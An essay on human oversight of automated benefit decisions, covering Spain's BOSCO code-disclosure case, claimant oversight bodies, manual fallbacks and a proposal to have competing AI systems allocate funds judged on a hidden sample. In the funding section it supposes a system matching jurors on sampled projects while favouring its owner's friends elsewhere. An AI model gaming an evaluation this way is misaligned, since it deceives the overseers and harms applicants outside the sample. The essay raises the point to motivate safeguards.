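Spanish electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public authorities, sought access to the program. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the responsible ministry to release the technical specification, the test results and other documents explaining how BOSCO worked, but let it withhold the source code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed that year that errors in BOSCO had kept eligible people from getting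 the discount.

Two lower courts agreed that the ministry could withhold the code. They held that intellectual property law protected it, and they accepted a government expert's warning that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness and reach connected databases. Those databases held tax records and sensitive details such as which applicants were victims of gender violence. The second court also accepted the state's argument that BOSCO was only a tool. In the state's view, legal control had not suffered because judges could still review the resulting decision.

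That last argument leaves out how hard it is to challenge a refusal without knowing what caused it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the ministry to hand over the code. Its ruling, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), derives a principle of "algorithmic transparency" from the constitutional right of access to public information. Under this principle, authorities that automate decisions must give citizens enough information to understand how the system basically works, which may require disclosing the source code. The judges thought this especially important where a program decides on social rights for people in need.

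A specification and source code help outsiders find different faults. Someone who compares the specification with the statute can discover that the ministry misread the law. She needs the code, or a great many test claims, to discover that the program departs from its specification. As an alternative, Civio requested only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the legal conditions were there. Releasing only that part would presumably have exposed less to attackers.

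Civio reports that at the end of 2025 it still did not have the code, even though it had won its case. The case had taken more than six years and needed an organisation with a lawyer and some technical skill, which a refused customer does not have. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly write that American claimants usually cannot afford an expert to examine a system.

An agency that uses a language model could publish the instructions it gives the model, the model's version, and the model's answers to a few hundred invented claims. It would publish these instead of source code, which would not show how the model interprets the word "regularly". Anyone who knows the law could read the answers without being a programmer.

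### Oversight before launch and after

BOSCO was already deciding who got the discount before Civio saw any documents. *Rethinking the Loop*, which the Center for Democracy and Technology published with a group of American benefits advocates, proposes involving claimants, front-line staff and developers much earlier. They would take part when the agency first asks whether it needs an algorithm, then during procurement, testing and approval, and for as long as the system runs. According to the paper, American agencies that consult the public at all tend to do so after finalising their plans.

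They also want a body of claimants to have formal powers, ideally including the power to approve or refuse a system. Failing that, it could demand information from the agency and its contractors, and it would have staff to explain technical documents and more than the usual 30 days to read them. Its members would be paid, and the pay would not count against their benefits.

If a panel of claimants uses its power to refuse a system that parliament has authorised, people keep the final say, but they are not the people voters elected. Claimants also have an interest in generous results. The power to demand information raises neither problem, and it could have helped in Australia, where the Ombudsman found that the government had held no meaningful consultation on its aged-care algorithm.

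Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of oversight to offset the savings that agencies hope for, and they advise an agency without enough staff for long-term oversight to be extremely cautious about adopting a system at all. They acknowledge that little research exists on what such oversight should look like. Their proposals draw on experience of challenging harmful systems, which is good evidence of what goes wrong but weaker evidence that a particular remedy works.

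### Being able to switch the system off

A minister's power to suspend a system, like a veto, is useful only if there is a workable fallback. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies be able to switch quickly to a process run entirely by people. Most current payments could continue at their last amount, so staff would mainly handle new claims and changes.

Suppose an agency receives 3,000 new claims a week and only ten trained officials remain, each able to decide 100 claims a week by hand. If the system is suspended, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week, and after eight weeks 16,000 people are waiting. A minister who foresees this will hesitate to suspend the system, even if she is fairly sure that it is misapplying the law. With 30 officials there would be no backlog.

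Few agencies will pay 20 people just to wait for an emergency, so these staff could do other work, such as the random audits, which would also keep them in practice. The agency should test the arrangement by turning off the software for one district for a week and measuring how many claims staff finish and how many they get wrong. I know of no published test of this kind at a benefits agency, so the case for it rests on the reasoning about fallbacks.

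A cheaper option is to pay first and check later. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when oversight falls behind and delays decisions. If the agency paid all 16,000 waiting applicants a £300 grant and 5% turned out to be ineligible, it would have wrongly spent £240,000. But the Dutch state also paid childcare allowance first and checked later. Provisional payment is safe for claimants only if the law limits what the agency can reclaim from someone who applied honestly.

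When monitoring finds a problem in an automated system, New Zealand's ministry can either bring people back into the process or correct the fault as soon as practicable, while the person accountable for the process accepts the risk. It does not have to suspend the system, so the software may keep deciding claims in the meantime. That is reasonable if the fault is a misspelt letter, but much less so if it is a wrongful refusal, where the claimant bears most of the risk that the accountable person has accepted.

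### Judging a sample and letting software do the rest

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed having several AI systems compete to allocate funds. Each system proposes a complete allocation. People carefully judge a small sample of the cases, and the allocation closest to their judgements wins.

Suppose a fund has to divide money among 10,000 software projects. Jurors study three of them and award £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000. One system had proposed £45,000, £35,000 and £20,000 for these projects, and another £60,000, £20,000 and £20,000. The first is off by £10,000 in total and the second by £20,000, so the fund uses the first system's figures for all 10,000 projects. A real sample would be larger, and the organisers would have to keep it secret until the systems had submitted their answers. Otherwise a system could match the jurors on the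 sampled projects and favour its owner's friends elsewhere.

This arrangement lets people control the general direction of spending without having to read every file or express their values as a formula. No single vendor sets the agenda, and the runner-up can take over if the winner misbehaves.

This arrangement gives individual applicants very little protection, because nobody has looked at the projects outside the sample and the jurors' judgements supply no rule that an applicant could cite on appeal. It is particularly weak on rare cases. If 1% of projects are of an unusual kind and the jurors judge 100, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them. A system could then get all of those projects wrong and still win. The allocation closest to the jurors' judgements may also be a bad one if all the competing systems are poor.

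A fund for open-source software can accept this because no project has a right to a grant. It is not enough for a benefits agency, because the mother is either entitled to her £300 or not, however good the results are on average. The agency could still use the method to choose between systems, as long as it kept referral and appeal for individual claims.

### Do exceptions favour people who know how to ask?

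Several of these designs let an official decide differently from the software, which brings back the inconsistency that automation was meant to remove. They may also favor applicants who have an adviser over equally deserving applicants who do not. If there are 1,000 refused applicants in each group, 20% of those with advisers and 4% of those without ask for an exception, and half of the requests from each group succeed, then 100 people with advisers get an exception and 20 people without advisers do.

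Those figures are invented, but the concern is realistic. American disability claimants with a representative won much more often than those without one, and judges' overrides in Kentucky widened a racial gap.

Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, argue that governments need not choose between discretion and consistency, because officials could have more freedom if managers used AI to check whether those officials treated people in similar circumstances alike. This policy argument offers no new data, and it leaves a gap because somebody has to decide which circumstances count as similar. If the software compares two mothers by how many nights their sons stay, but not by who pays for the heating, that choice is already an interpretation of "lives alone".

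A better approach is to make exceptions depend less on who asks for them. When an official reports that a rule has produced a bad result, the agency can look for everyone with the same facts and treat them the same way, including those who never complained. If the same exception keeps recurring, the ministry should write it into the rule. Random audits can cover people who did not ask and show whether officials grant exceptions more readily to some groups. Two officials may still disagree in a small number of unusual cases. I think that inconsistency is acceptable, because the all-or-nothing reading of the Dutch childcare rules was consistent and harmed every family it covered.

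In the table, "gives" means a design grants someone a power, and "helps" means it makes a power someone already has easier to use.

| Design | Writing the rules | Interpreting them | Overriding one result | Reviewing on appeal | Suspending the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship clause | No | No | Gives | Helps | No |
| Referral with a written reason | Helps | Gives | Gives, for referred claims | Helps | No |
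| Independent appeal | No | Gives, in the cases it hears | No | Gives | No |
| Random audits | Helps | Helps | No | No | Helps |
| Published rules and code | Helps | Helps | No | Helps | No |
| Oversight across the system's life | Helps | Helps | No | No | Gives, if the body can refuse a system |
| Tested manual fallback | No | No | No | No | Helps |
| Buterin's judged sample | Gives, by example | No | No | No | Helps |
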